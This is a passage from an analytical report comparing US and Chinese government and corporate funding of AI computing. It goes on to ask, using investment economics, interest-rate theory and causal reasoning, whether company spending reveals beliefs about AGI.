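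The Senate committee therefore moved nearly $69 billion of the mandatory request into its regular bill. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, $40.6 billion of this went to multiyear munitions contracts, $9.4 billion to the Golden Dome missile shield and $5.7 billion to F-35 fighters. That leaves about $13 billion, so the committee cannot have moved most of the $46 billion for AI infrastructure. MeriTalk's account of the shifted items does not mention AI data centres.

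Reconciliation has gone badly. Mesa (2026) reported in *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"* that the House adopted a budget resolution by two votes in July, with $60 billion for defence, and that the Senate had not voted on one before the midterm elections. If the House cut every item in the same proportion, the $46 billion would shrink to about $8 billion. On 12 November Trump urged Senate Republicans to pass the whole $350 billion before Democrats take control of Congress in January. Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defence spending panel, had already said that Congress was out of time, according to Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*.

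Citing the Congressional Research Service, The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026) reported that Congress had passed no regular fiscal 2027 spending bill by 1 October, and that a stopgap funds the government until 11 December, largely at 2026 levels. The stopgap therefore provides no money for a programme that received none in 2026. As of mid-November, Congress had provided none of the $4.2 billion.

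### Energy Department computers and civilian research

The Office of Management and Budget's *Budget of the U.S. Government* proposes $1.2 billion to support seven AI supercomputers at two Energy Department laboratories, Argonne in Illinois and Oak Ridge in Tennessee. The money would come from funds that Congress provided for other energy projects in the 2021 infrastructure law. Congress would have to approve the change of purpose, and the plan remained a proposal because no regular appropriations bill was in force.

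These machines are partly company projects. In October 2025 the department announced five AI systems for Argonne, with Nvidia and other partners, and two for Oak Ridge, with the chipmaker AMD. At Oak Ridge the companies agreed to supply equipment and capital and to share the computing time with the government. A $1.2 billion public budget line may therefore support more hardware than it pays for, and some of that hardware will do commercial work.

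Elsewhere the administration wants to cut civilian science funding heavily. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the country's university research in computing, would fall from $8.75 billion to just under $4 billion, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). The NSF expects it could then fund 7% of the proposals it receives, down from 18%. Its AI research would get $655.2 million, less than in 2025.

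Funding for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would fall from $1.85 billion to $854 million. About two-thirds of that cut comes from removing one-off projects that members of Congress had added. NIST's AI spending would rise from $56 million to $73 million. Most of the increase would go to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced AI models for security risks and would have a total budget of $27 million.

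Other agencies would follow the same pattern. The Energy Department's Office of Science would lose $1.1 billion, though the request protects its work on AI and high-performance computing. The National Institutes of Health, the main funder of medical research, would lose $5 billion, according to Buntz (2026) in *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding*. Even defence research would lose $3 billion for basic work and $1 billion for applied work, according to CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb* (2026).

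The requests are a bad guide to what agencies will get. The administration asked for about $3.9 billion for the NSF in fiscal 2026, and Congress gave it $8.75 billion. CSIS reports that some appropriators are resisting cuts again this year, while others are considering moderate ones.

The Genesis Mission has a similar gap between announcement and funding. Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025, directing the Energy Department to connect the government's supercomputers, laboratories and scientific data in one AI platform. He set a goal of doubling the productivity of American research within a decade, but the mission had no defined budget. The House Science Committee identifies $265 million in related funding in the 2025 reconciliation law, with $150 million for preparing the Energy Department's scientific data for AI and $115 million for AI in nuclear security.

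Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026) reports a larger figure. In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House committee that the NSF, NASA and other agencies would provide $5 billion for AI in science. That is more than the administration wants to give the whole NSF next year. The pledge mostly redirects research money, because agencies that pay for AI projects from their own budgets have less for everything else. Total federal research funding would still fall.

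### Support without a spending line

The government also helps companies pay for chips and data centres in ways that don't appear in AI contract counts or budget requests. The largest form of this help is a tax rule in the July 2025 reconciliation law, which lets a company deduct the whole cost of a server from its taxable profit in the first year. Normally, it would spread the deduction over several years. The rule also covers much of the power and cooling equipment in a data centre, but not the building. An earlier version of this relief was shrinking each year and would have ended in 2027.

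Suppose a company buys $100 billion of servers. At the 21% federal tax rate, deducting the full cost in the first year cuts that year's tax by $21 billion, provided the company has enough profit to deduct it from. Under the ordinary schedule, it would deduct a fifth of the cost in the first year and save $4.2 billion. The company pays the difference back later, because it has no deductions left for those servers, but it gains the use of $16.8 billion for a few years. At an interest rate of 8%, that is worth about $2.6 billion, or 2.6% of the price.

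If half of what the four largest American spenders plan for 2026, about $365 billion, qualified for the write-off, the lasting gain over the ordinary schedule would be about $9.5 billion. That is more than agencies obligated under AI contracts in two and a half years. The Treasury would also collect roughly $61 billion less in the first year but would get most of it back later. These estimates are rough, and the share of eligible equipment may be higher. Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation estimated that restoring the write-off would cost about $363 billion over ten years, but that figure covers every industry.

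In August 2025 the US government took a stake of nearly 10% in Intel for $8.9 billion. It paid with $5.7 billion of grants that Intel had been awarded under the 2022 CHIPS Act but had not yet received, and $3.2 billion from a programme for secure military chips. Congress had provided the money years earlier, so the deal gave taxpayers shares in return for it without adding to total spending. Intel makes mostly general-purpose processors, so the stake mainly supports the chip industry, and only a little of it supports frontier compute.

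### China's state money, layer by layer

China's budget has a large line for science and technology but none for AI. China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* (2025) gives the 2025 figure as 1.24 trillion yuan, or about $177 billion at 7 yuan to the dollar, up 95.9 billion yuan on the year before. That line covers everything from space flight to crop research. To estimate AI spending from it, an analyst has to assume AI's share, and each percentage point is worth about $1.8 billion. China's spending on basic science rose by 16.3%, according to CSIS, while the American request would cut such spending. CSIS does not say how much of China's increase went to AI.

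Beijing also invests through state funds, including the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, which registered in January 2025 with about 60 billion yuan ($8.6 billion). Most of that money came from the third phase of the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund, through which the state has financed chipmakers since 2014. The Big Fund's three phases have registered capital of roughly 139 billion, 204 billion and 344 billion yuan. Adding the AI fund to the third phase therefore counts most of the 60 billion yuan twice.

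The third phase is only partly budget money. The finance ministry is the largest shareholder with 60 billion yuan, and six big state-owned banks together account for 114 billion. Shareholders promise the registered capital and pay it in over years, as the fund finds investments, so it is closer to an American obligation than to an outlay. Chips are also only the first step towards compute, and much of the Big Fund's money has gone into factories that make ordinary chips for phones and cars.

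Guidance funds inflate the headline figures further. A government puts in the first part of the money and invites local governments, state companies and private investors to add the rest, but the announcement usually gives the target for the total. In 2025 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, set up a fund to draw "nearly one trillion yuan" into technology companies. Chinese press reports later put the central government's own contribution at about 100 billion yuan, so the remaining target of roughly 900 billion depends on other investors.

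*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (2024), by Martin Beraja, Wenwei Peng, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, counts about $184 billion of investment by Chinese government venture capital funds in 9,623 AI companies between 2000 and 2023. These funds invested across more of the country than private funds did. They chose companies that looked weaker at the time, but those companies then grew faster than the ones private funds picked. Private investors often followed the government into the same firms, which is the funds' purpose.

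Funds actually invested that $184 billion, so it is better evidence than a target. But it was spread over 23 years and thousands of firms that make software, cameras or robots, and few of those firms buy frontier compute. It averages $8 billion a year, although the funds invested much more in the second half of the period than in the first.

State banks lend much more than the funds invest. At the end of 2024, small technology companies owed Chinese banks 3.27 trillion yuan, 21.2% more than a year earlier. China Banking News does not give a separate figure for AI companies, but the Bank of China alone has promised 1 trillion yuan for AI. The state's subsidy on any of these loans is the discount on the interest. If the banks charged these companies one percentage point less than a commercial lender would, the discount on 3.27 trillion yuan would be about 33 billion yuan a year ($4.7 billion).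 Bad loans would add to the cost later.

Three listed telecom operators controlled by the central government, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, build most of the state's data centres. For 2025 they planned to invest about 290 billion yuan ($41 billion). Most of that went on phone and broadband networks. China Mobile, the largest, budgeted 151.2 billion yuan, of which 37.3 billion was for computing. Counting the operators' whole budgets as AI spending would overstate that spending several times over.

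Provinces also help with running costs. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that local governments in places such as Gansu and Guizhou were offering subsidies that cut the power bills of some large data centres by up to half, if the centres used Chinese chips. Like the American tax write-off, these subsidies lower the cost of company investment and have no published national total.

### Counts that mix state and company money

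Some estimates combine all of this in one figure. Researchers led by Zhang Yu at Renmin University, cited by China Banking News, expected Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and the three telecom operators to invest 490 billion yuan ($70 billion) in AI in 2025, about 58% more than in 2024. China Banking News counts this as corporate investment, although the three telecom operators are state-controlled.

In June 2025, Bank of America analysts estimated that Chinese AI capital spending for the year would be 600–700 billion yuan ($86–100 billion), with up to 400 billion yuan from the government and about $24 billion from the big internet companies. The government is the largest spender in the bank's estimate, whereas companies are the largest in the Renmin count. Part of the difference arises because the two classify the telecom operators differently, though they may also disagree about the amounts.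 Adding the Renmin total to the bank's government figure would count the operators twice.

The same yuan could be counted four times, in bank finance, the third phase of the Big Fund, the national AI fund and the telecom operators' investment. For example, a state bank buys shares in the Big Fund's third phase, which puts money into the AI fund. The AI fund invests in a start-up, which rents servers from China Telecom, and China Telecom uses the rent to buy more servers.

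### Two national computing plans

Two reports in 2026 gave much larger numbers for the next five years. In June, *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) relayed Bloomberg's account of a draft plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan on a national network of AI data centres. The National Development and Reform Commission would lead the plan, which would join the sites into a single grid by 2028. China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of them. Local suppliers, including Huawei, would have to provide at least 80% of the core technology, including chips. Government borrowing would provide part of the money.

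If Beijing adopts the plan, it will be the clearest case of state spending on AI compute in either country, at about 400 billion yuan a year. But Bloomberg's sources were unnamed, and the plan was a draft. The operators might pay for a good part of it from existing budgets, so the 2 trillion yuan could include less new money than it appears to. Chinese chips may also provide less computing per yuan than Nvidia's best products, so the network could have less computing power than an American one of the same price.

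The second number is from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. According to Exame (2026), a Brazilian business magazine, the ministry wants China to have 9,800 exaflops of "intelligent computing" by 2030, up from 2,180 in June 2026. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second. Official Chinese figures of this kind normally use 16-bit numbers, which AI chips process quickly, and on that basis 9,800 exaflops equals roughly ten million of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022. The target is ambitious in absolute terms, but the growth it requires is modest compared with the recent pace. Capacity rose by 177% in the year to June, and reaching the target by the end of 2030 would take only about 40% a year.

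The plan also foresees 3.8 trillion yuan (about $534 billion) of investment in "information infrastructure" between 2026 and 2030. Exame describes this as data centres, networks and other processing resources, so the sum is not only for computers. Phone masts and fibre-optic cables are expensive, and three telecom operators alone would invest about 1.45 trillion yuan over the five years if they continued at their 2025 rate.

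Exame does not split the total between the state and companies, but a purely public budget of that size is very unlikely. The ministry's previous five-year plan for the communications industry, from 2021, set a target of 3.7 trillion yuan for the whole industry's investment in information and communications infrastructure. If the new figure measures the same thing, it is barely higher, and it is a forecast of what operators, internet companies and others will invest.

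Company budgets support this reading. ByteDance was considering spending up to $70 billion (490 billion yuan) in 2026. Five years at that rate, plus five years of the three operators' spending at its 2025 level, would come to about 3.9 trillion yuan. That exceeds the ministry's total of 3.8 trillion, even without Alibaba or Tencent. ByteDance spends part of its budget outside China and may not reach the upper figure, so the sum is weak evidence on its own. Still, the ministry's total leaves no room for a large state programme on top of what companies already plan.

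The two plans may overlap heavily. The planning agency's 2 trillion yuan would pay for data centres in the same years, mostly through operators whose investment the ministry presumably counts. Adding the plans to get 5.8 trillion yuan would almost certainly count some spending twice.

### Which figures can be compared

The table converts yuan at 7 to the dollar, so some figures differ a little from those in the press.

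| What the figures measure | United States | China | Comparable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government AI contracts | $7.2 billion obligated, September 2023 to March 2026 | no published count | No |
| Planned state-led AI computing | $46 billion requested for the Pentagon, $1.2 billion for the Energy Department | draft plan for 2 trillion yuan ($286 billion) over five years | Loosely |
| Support for chipmakers | $39 billion of CHIPS Act incentives, including most or all of the Intel stake | 344 billion yuan ($49 billion) in the Big Fund's third phase | Roughly |
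| State fund for AI companies | none of this kind | 60 billion yuan ($8.6 billion), mostly from the Big Fund | No |
| Research budgets | $8.75 billion for the NSF in 2026 | 1.24 trillion yuan ($177 billion) for all science and technology in 2025 | No |
| Tax relief and subsidies | about $363 billion over ten years for first-year write-offs, all industries | local power subsidies, no national total | No |
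| Bank loans to small technology companies | no state-bank equivalent | 3.27 trillion yuan ($467 billion) owed at the end of 2024 | No |
| Main investors in 2025 | $410 billion of capital spending by four companies | 490 billion yuan ($70 billion) on AI by three internet companies and three state operators | Loosely |
| Investment from 2026 | $720–740 billion by four companies in 2026 alone | 3.8 trillion yuan ($543 billion) for 2026–2030, networks included | Only per year |

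The chip row allows the safest comparison between the two countries. Both governments gave chipmakers similar sums to build factories at home, and the two kinds of support have looked more alike since Washington swapped Intel's grants for shares. The American column leaves out an uncapped tax credit for chip factories, which the 2025 law raised from 25% to 35% of the cost, and the Chinese column leaves out local governments' own chip funds.

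The computing row needs more care because both figures are proposals, and the Pentagon's is less likely to go ahead. The Chinese plan covers five years, and reconciliation money usually stays available for several, so neither figure is annual. American military data centres would serve the government, whereas China Mobile and China Telecom would sell much of their capacity to companies and expect to earn back some of the cost.

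The figures in the last two rows differ in the periods they cover and in what they include. The ministry's 3.8 trillion yuan is a five-year total, or about $109 billion a year, roughly a seventh of what the four American companies plan to spend in 2026. But the Chinese total includes phone networks, which AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile run in the United States, and the American total includes Amazon's warehouses and whatever the four companies build abroad. In the 2025 row, the American figure covers all capital spending and the Chinese figure covers only AI. Some of these differences raise the ratio and others lower it, so a ratio of six or seven to one is enough to show which country's industry is building more, but not by how much.

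The remaining rows have no true counterpart in the other country. China's $177 billion science budget is not comparable to the NSF's $8.75 billion, because the first is a whole country's public spending on science and the second is a single agency's budget. Bank loans and tax relief are even harder to compare, because their headline totals are many times what they cost the state.

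## Does a company that invests this much expect AGI?

Company spending can be evidence of what a government believes about AGI only if it shows what the company itself believes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of ways to predict when AGI will arrive, treats the spending of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta as a "market weight signal". Earlier AI booms never attracted money on this scale, and the companies stand to lose it if they are wrong. But the review also explains why companies may spend this much without being confident in AGI. It would be catastrophic for a company if a competitor got there first, and a few very rich companies may have nowhere better to put their cash.

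Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet can justify most of what they are building with the cloud sales they expect over the next few years. AGI is a bigger reason to invest for Meta and for the AI laboratories, which are some of the three companies' largest customers.

### Customers who have already signed

The simplest reason to build a data centre is that someone has agreed to rent it. A company's backlog is the value of signed contracts that it has not yet counted as revenue. Before their October results, Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet had a combined backlog of nearly $1.7 trillion, almost three times the $600 billion they planned to spend this year, according to The Korea Times' *Big Tech earnings to test AI boom amid market turmoil*. On Amazon's October earnings call, Andy Jassy said the AWS backlog was $578 billion. He also said that AWS installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers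 take the capacity almost as soon as it is ready.

On Microsoft's July 2026 earnings call, Amy Hood reported a contract backlog of $678 billion with an average duration of 2.3 years. About 30% of it, or $200 billion, should become revenue within twelve months. The backlog covers all of Microsoft's commercial contracts, including office software, so it measures more than chip rental. Many customers have ordinary reasons to buy, such as saving staff time. NHS England is giving Microsoft's Copilot assistant to 505,000 staff after a trial in which it saved participants an average of 43 minutes a day.

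Contracts do not explain all the building. Observer's *Why Andy Jassy Is Building AWS Faster Than Its Sales Are Growing* (2026) reports that AWS added about $147 billion of property and equipment in the first nine months of the year, up from $65 billion a year earlier, while its sales grew by 35%. Jeremy Roberts of Info-Tech Research Group told the magazine that Amazon was probably securing data centres so that it could grow as the market consolidates. Amazon could invest to gain market share without any view on AGI.

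### Old businesses and the fear of being late

Alphabet would have to respond to chatbots even if its managers thought AGI was impossible, because a chatbot that merely answers questions well could take much of its income from search. Google Search and related products brought in $63 billion in the third quarter, about half of the company's revenue. Their growth slowed from 19% in the first quarter to 12% in the third, and Chittum reports that investors fear AI is "cannibalizing the franchise".

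Microsoft also uses its computing capacity to protect older products. When chips were short in January, it gave them first to its own products such as Copilot, then to its research teams and then to Azure customers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly half of Microsoft's commercial contract backlog is tied to OpenAI*. A company that expected AGI within a few years might have put research first. But Microsoft also relies on OpenAI for frontier research, so this order is only weak evidence of what it expects.

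Executives have been open about their fear of being late. On Alphabet's July 2024 earnings call, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that the risk of underinvesting was dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting, and that Alphabet could find other uses for any surplus infrastructure. In a September 2025 podcast, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that moving too slowly was the bigger risk. He gave the example of a company that plans for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to arrive in five years, only for it to arrive in three.

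Both men were comparing losses, and a company can fear a loss that it thinks is unlikely. Suppose building too much would waste $50 billion if AI disappointed, while building too little would cost $500 billion in lost business if AI became hugely profitable. Building is the better bet if the chance of huge profits is above about 9%, the point at which the expected loss is about $45 billion either way. A company could therefore sincerely say that underinvesting was the greater risk and still think that the boom would probably disappoint.

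Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, expected companies to build too much but went ahead with building anyway. He said in a 2025 interview that "there will be overbuild" and that "everybody's going to race", as quoted by the economist Caleb Maresca in the forum post *Strategic wealth accumulation under transformative AI*. In the same interview, he dismissed companies' claims to have reached AGI as benchmark hacking and proposed testing instead whether the world economy was growing by 10% a year.

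### Cheap money

Companies also build more when capital is cheap. In June 2026 Alphabet raised $49.6 billion by issuing shares and $20.3 billion by issuing bonds, according to iDNES.cz's Czech report *Alphabet ve druhém čtvrtletí téměř zečtyřnásobil zisk, tržby překonaly odhady*. On 1 December Amazon priced $13 billion of convertible notes, which usually pay less interest than ordinary bonds because investors can exchange them for shares. Hood said that Microsoft would raise outside money "when we believe it is attractive to do so", according to NDTV Profit's *Microsoft's Surging Cloud Sales Show AI Spending Paying Off*, an answer that a finance chief could give about any kind of factory.

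Borrowing is getting more expensive. The Korea Times reported rising bond yields at CoreWeave, a smaller firm that rents out AI chips, and a record cost of insuring Meta's debt. Amazon and Alphabet still plan to spend more in 2027, so cheap financing cannot be their only motive.

### Can cloud revenue pay for it?

The four companies plan to spend about $730 billion in 2026. Suppose two thirds of this, $487 billion, buys chips and servers that last five years, and one third, $243 billion, buys buildings and power equipment that last fifteen. Depreciation, which spreads an asset's cost over its life, would then be about $97 billion a year for the chips and servers and $16 billion for the buildings and power equipment, or roughly $114 billion in all.

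Cloud revenue is growing by more than that. In the third quarter, Google Cloud brought in $15.6 billion more than a year earlier (Asianet Newsable, *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours*, 2026), and AWS brought in about $13 billion more (Financial Express, *Amazon Q3 operating income jumps 61% to $28.1 billion*, 2026). Azure's revenue grew 48% to $33.2 billion, an increase of about $10.8 billion (Martin, *Microsoft's profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending*, 2026). Together that is about $39 billion in a quarter, or $157 billion a year.

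Cloud companies also pay for electricity, staff and repairs. If these took 30% of the extra revenue, $110 billion would remain, slightly less than the depreciation. The companies also need a return on the $730 billion they have tied up, and a 5% annual return would be about $36 billion.

Reported profits look healthier. Combined operating income at AWS and Google Cloud rose by $13.9 billion in the third quarter, almost half of their extra revenue, even after depreciation. But depreciation lags behind spending. Marek Pokorný, an analyst at the Czech investment firm Portu, warned in July that the cost of Alphabet's new capacity would fully affect its profits only in later years.

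The comparison is rough in other ways too. Much of this year's revenue growth came from equipment the companies bought earlier, when budgets were smaller. The 2026 purchases will need similar growth in 2027 and after. Meta has no cloud revenue to set against its share of the $730 billion, and leaving Meta out cuts the yearly depreciation to about $92 billion.

Jassy expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. He also thinks its annual revenue can reach $1 trillion in five to ten years, up from a current annualized $184 billion. That would take growth of about 40% a year over five years, or 18% over ten. While 18% would be unremarkable for a cloud business, five years at 40% is much harder to imagine unless AI takes over a good deal of the work people now do, so Jassy's forecast may include something close to AGI without naming it.

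### What short-lived chips reveal

The result of the example depends mostly on how long chips last. In July, Microsoft raised the assumed lifespan of its data centres from 15 years to 25. Alphabet expects its servers to last six years. If better chips made today's chips uneconomic after three years, depreciation would exceed the growth in cloud revenue.

| Life of chips and servers | Life of buildings | Yearly depreciation on $730 billion |
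| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 years | 15 years | $114 billion |
| 5 years | 25 years | $107 billion |
| 6 years | 15 years | $97 billion |
| 3 years | 15 years | $178 billion |

How long an asset lasts also limits what we can infer about a company's beliefs from its purchase. A chip bought in 2026 must earn back most of its price by about 2031, so buying it reflects expectations about the next few years. According to Hood, such short-lived assets have risen from 50% to about 75% of Microsoft's capital spending in a year.

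Investment on this scale doesn't show whether a company expects AGI, because a company that expects AGI in 2029 and one that expects four years of strong software sales would both buy chips.

Chip orders are also easy to stop. In July, an analyst asked Hood how Microsoft would protect itself if the industry had built too much. She replied that chips have short lead times, so "you just slow down" if demand changes, and that Microsoft could delay much of the construction as well. Nadella added that people in the industry were all reading a book about 1873, the year a railway boom ended in a financial panic. Because a company can slow its spending, a budget of $170 billion is a series of smaller decisions, each of which needs only a near-term forecast.

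### Laboratories and founders

Expectations of AGI affect the hyperscalers' plans partly through their customers. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) quotes Sam Altman's remark in early 2024 that AGI would be a reality in five years, "give or take". OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, predicted in 2025 that powerful AI systems would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027.

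These laboratories have promised to buy enormous amounts of computing. In October 2025 OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026), and in February 2026 it committed to another $100 billion from AWS over eight years. It relies on investors to help pay these bills. Investors who value OpenAI at hundreds of billions of dollars are paying partly for the chance that it builds AGI, and some of their money pays for Microsoft's and Amazon's data centres.

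Microsoft's backlog grew by 84% in the year to June 2026, but by only 25% without OpenAI. The total rose by about $310 billion, and other customers can have supplied at most $92 billion of that, so OpenAI accounted for at least 70% of the growth. OpenAI's share of current revenue is much smaller, at 11% ($10 billion) in the third quarter, up from about 7% in the previous financial year. Microsoft says that customers other than frontier AI companies supplied nearly 90% of its cloud revenue in that year.

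Microsoft can sign these contracts without expecting AGI, as long as it believes OpenAI will pay. At the end of September OpenAI owed it $7.2 billion, up from $6 billion in June. Microsoft also owns about 24% of OpenAI, so it gains if OpenAI's investors are right about AGI. Hyperscalers also fund some of the demand for their own services. Microsoft announced a $5 billion investment in Anthropic alongside Anthropic's purchase of $30 billion of Azure capacity, according to Storyboard18's *Microsoft's OpenAI bet drives $7.6 billion profit jump*. Microsoft's investment could have paid for at most a sixth of that purchase.

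Microsoft's October 2025 agreement with OpenAI provided for a panel of independent experts to check any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. The provision shows that Microsoft took the possibility of AGI seriously, but not that it expected AGI, because companies also write contracts for events they think unlikely.

Zuckerberg has been the most explicit of the four chief executives. In July 2025 he wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight". He controls most of Meta's votes, so its budget is unusually good evidence of what one person believes. But Meta also uses AI to choose the posts and advertisements people see, which gives it a reason to buy chips whether or not he expects superintelligence.

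Jassy has the largest budget but sounds the least like someone racing to build a single decisive machine. He told analysts that within two to three years six to eight models could each handle at least 95% of workloads, and that "there is not one tool to rule the world" (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*). He has a reason to say so, because AWS sells access to many companies' models. Amazon also used the name AGI for the group that built its Nova models, so a company's use of the term is weak evidence of what it expects.

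Meta has the smallest budget of the four companies, but if belief in AGI drove spending, it might have the largest. Meta is smaller than the others, though, and spends a larger share of its revenue.

### What the bond market expects

Investors also have money at stake. In a January 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, which later became an academic paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates reveal whether investors expect transformative AI. Someone who expects to be ten times richer in 2040 has little reason to save now and good reason to borrow. If most people expected this, they would want to borrow more than others would lend, and rates would rise. Rates would also rise if people expected AI to kill everyone, because savings would then be useless.

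Economists often write the first part as *r* = *ρ* + *γg*, where *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is how impatient people are, *g* is the growth rate of consumption and *γ* is how strongly people want to keep consumption even over time. If *ρ* is 1%, *γ* is 1 and growth is 2%, the interest rate is 3%. If AGI raised growth to 30%, the rate would be 31%. Chow and colleagues found that 30- to 50-year real rates were low and concluded that either investors did not expect transformative AI for decades or markets were badly wrong.

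The test is better at detecting certainty about AGI than suspicion of it. Suppose AGI would arrive in ten years and raise growth from 2% to 30%. On the same assumptions, investors who were sure of this would demand about 22% a year on a thirty-year bond. They would demand about 5.3% if they gave it even odds and about 3.4% if they gave it a 10% chance, barely more than the 3% they would want if they ruled it out. An extra dollar means little to people who have become enormously rich, so the bond would be worth almost nothing to investors if AGI arrived, and its price depends almost entirely on the possibility that it doesn't. A 10% chance of AGI therefore lowers the price by only about a tenth, which adds little to the annual yield over thirty years. A company that builds because it sees a one-in-ten chance of AGI could hold the same view as bond investors.

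The theory is also disputed. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, argues that the effect depends on the kind of economic growth. Growth that brings more of the same goods makes an extra dollar less valuable in the future. But if AI produced a cure for ageing, people might want to save more now to afford it, which would push interest rates down.

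Maresca's two models make opposite predictions about interest rates. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), households that own more wealth when AI arrives get more of its labour, so people race to save beforehand, which pushes interest rates up. His 2026 model, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), allows for differences between investors. In that model, growth rises from 2% to 11%, but the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero, and the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%. The safe rate would rise by nine percentage points under the simple formula above. People who expect machines to take their jobs may want safe savings even in a booming economy, because the gains go to the machines' owners.

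Researchers have also studied how bond yields move when companies release new AI models. An earlier study implied that a set of releases in 2023 and 2024 had lowered long-term US government bond yields by 1.5 percentage points in total, from an average of around 4.25%. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) replicated the fall but found that yields rose by about a tenth of a percentage point around the typical release of an open-weight model, one that anyone can download. When open and closed models were both included, the total effect was hard to distinguish from zero. Even a clear result would be hard to interpret, because theorists disagree about whether AGI would raise or lower interest rates.

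The companies' own borrowing makes the test harder to use, because it tends to raise interest rates whatever lenders think about AGI.

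## How could company spending reveal a government's belief?

An observer who infers a government's belief from company budgets has to know why the two would move together. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* does not explain this connection. It calls the United States "obsessed" with the race to AGI, then turns directly to American technology companies' spending on data centres.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach offered a rule for such cases in *The Direction of Time* (1956). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020), the rule is that when two events occur together more often than chance would produce, either one causes the other or something else causes both. This allows three explanations for a link between a government's belief and company spending. The government's belief may change its policy, which may change what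 companies invest. Companies may persuade the government. Or companies and officials may both be reacting to the same progress in AI. All three can happen at once.

Reichenbach's rule applies to correlations, and nobody has measured one between company spending and government belief, because nobody observes what governments believe. The encyclopedia gives the example of battered, deep-fried seafood, which the British and the Japanese both eat. The recipe seems to have reached both from medieval Iberia, but two countries sharing a dish is not a statistical pattern. Similarly, one country whose companies spend heavily while its officials talk about AGI is a single case. An observer has to argue for the connection from what is known about how governments and companies behave.

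The rule works for separate events, but a state-owned company's data centres can appear in both a count of company investment and a list of state projects. The two totals would then rise together because the same data centres were counted twice, whatever anyone believed.

### Belief changes policy

A government that expects AGI soon might speed up building permits, guarantee loans or reserve electricity for data centres, and companies might then build more. Only the spending that the policy caused would be evidence of the government's belief. An observer could check whether investment rose after the policy began, and whether it rose most among the companies and regions it covered. If companies had announced the same budgets a year before the policy began, the policy probably explains little of their spending.

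The government's reason for the policy also matters. A loan guarantee open to any factory in a poor region is weak evidence of the government's view about AGI, even if a company uses it to build the largest AI data centre in the world.

### Companies persuade the government

Companies that have invested heavily in AI benefit when officials share their views, and they can lobby to persuade them. Officials may also adopt those views on their own, reasoning that firms risking so much money must have good grounds for them.

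If officials rely on companies' judgment about AGI, heavy company spending would make it more likely that the government believes AGI is near. That belief would not be independent confirmation, since the spending and the belief would both rest on the companies' own estimate. It might also be fragile, because officials would have little reason to keep it if the companies changed their minds.

A company can persuade officials to support it without leading them to any belief about AGI. A minister may grant a permit because the data centre brings jobs and tax revenue. The best evidence would therefore be what companies told officials, and whether the officials repeated the argument about AGI or the one about jobs.

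### Both respond to the same progress

Companies and officials can try the same models and read the same test results. If a new model impresses both, companies may spend more and officials may become more confident about AGI without any contact between the two groups. The encyclopedia's example is a barometer, which falls before a storm because a drop in air pressure causes both. A broken barometer that fails to fall doesn't make the storm any less likely.

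Suppose there is an even chance that AI is progressing fast this year. A government has a 50% chance of believing in AGI if progress is fast and a 10% chance if it is slow, or 30% overall. Companies have a 95% chance of spending heavily if progress is fast and a 65% chance if it is slow. Someone who knows only that companies are spending heavily should raise their estimate that the government believes in AGI from 30% to about 34%. Someone who already knows that progress is fast should put it at 50%, whether or not companies are spending heavily.

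Once an observer knows the common cause of two effects, one effect carries no further information about the other, which Reichenbach called screening off. Much of AI's progress, the common cause here, is public, so company spending adds little to what an informed observer already knows about a government's belief. Spending may still add something if there is a second common cause. For example, fear of falling behind a rival country could influence both companies and officials, and knowing how good the models are would not remove that link.

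### Why policy is better evidence than the investment it causes

If a government's belief about AGI affects companies only through policy, then company investment depends on that policy and on things unrelated to the belief, such as interest rates, customers and chip deliveries. Someone who already knew the policy in full would learn nothing more about the belief from the investment.

Information theory makes this exact. Let *B* be the government's belief, *P* its policy and *S* company spending. The three form a Markov chain, written *B* → *P* → *S*, if

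Pr(*B*, *P*, *S*) = Pr(*B*) × Pr(*P* | *B*) × Pr(*S* | *P*).

The last factor, the probability of the spending given the policy, does not depend on the belief. *The fundamental thermodynamic bounds on finite models* (2019) gives the condition that the probability of each outcome at the end of the chain must depend only on the state of the middle link.

The mutual information *I*(*B*; *P*) is the average amount by which learning the policy reduces uncertainty about the belief. The usual unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. The data-processing inequality then states that

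*I*(*B*; *S*) ≤ *I*(*B*; *P*).

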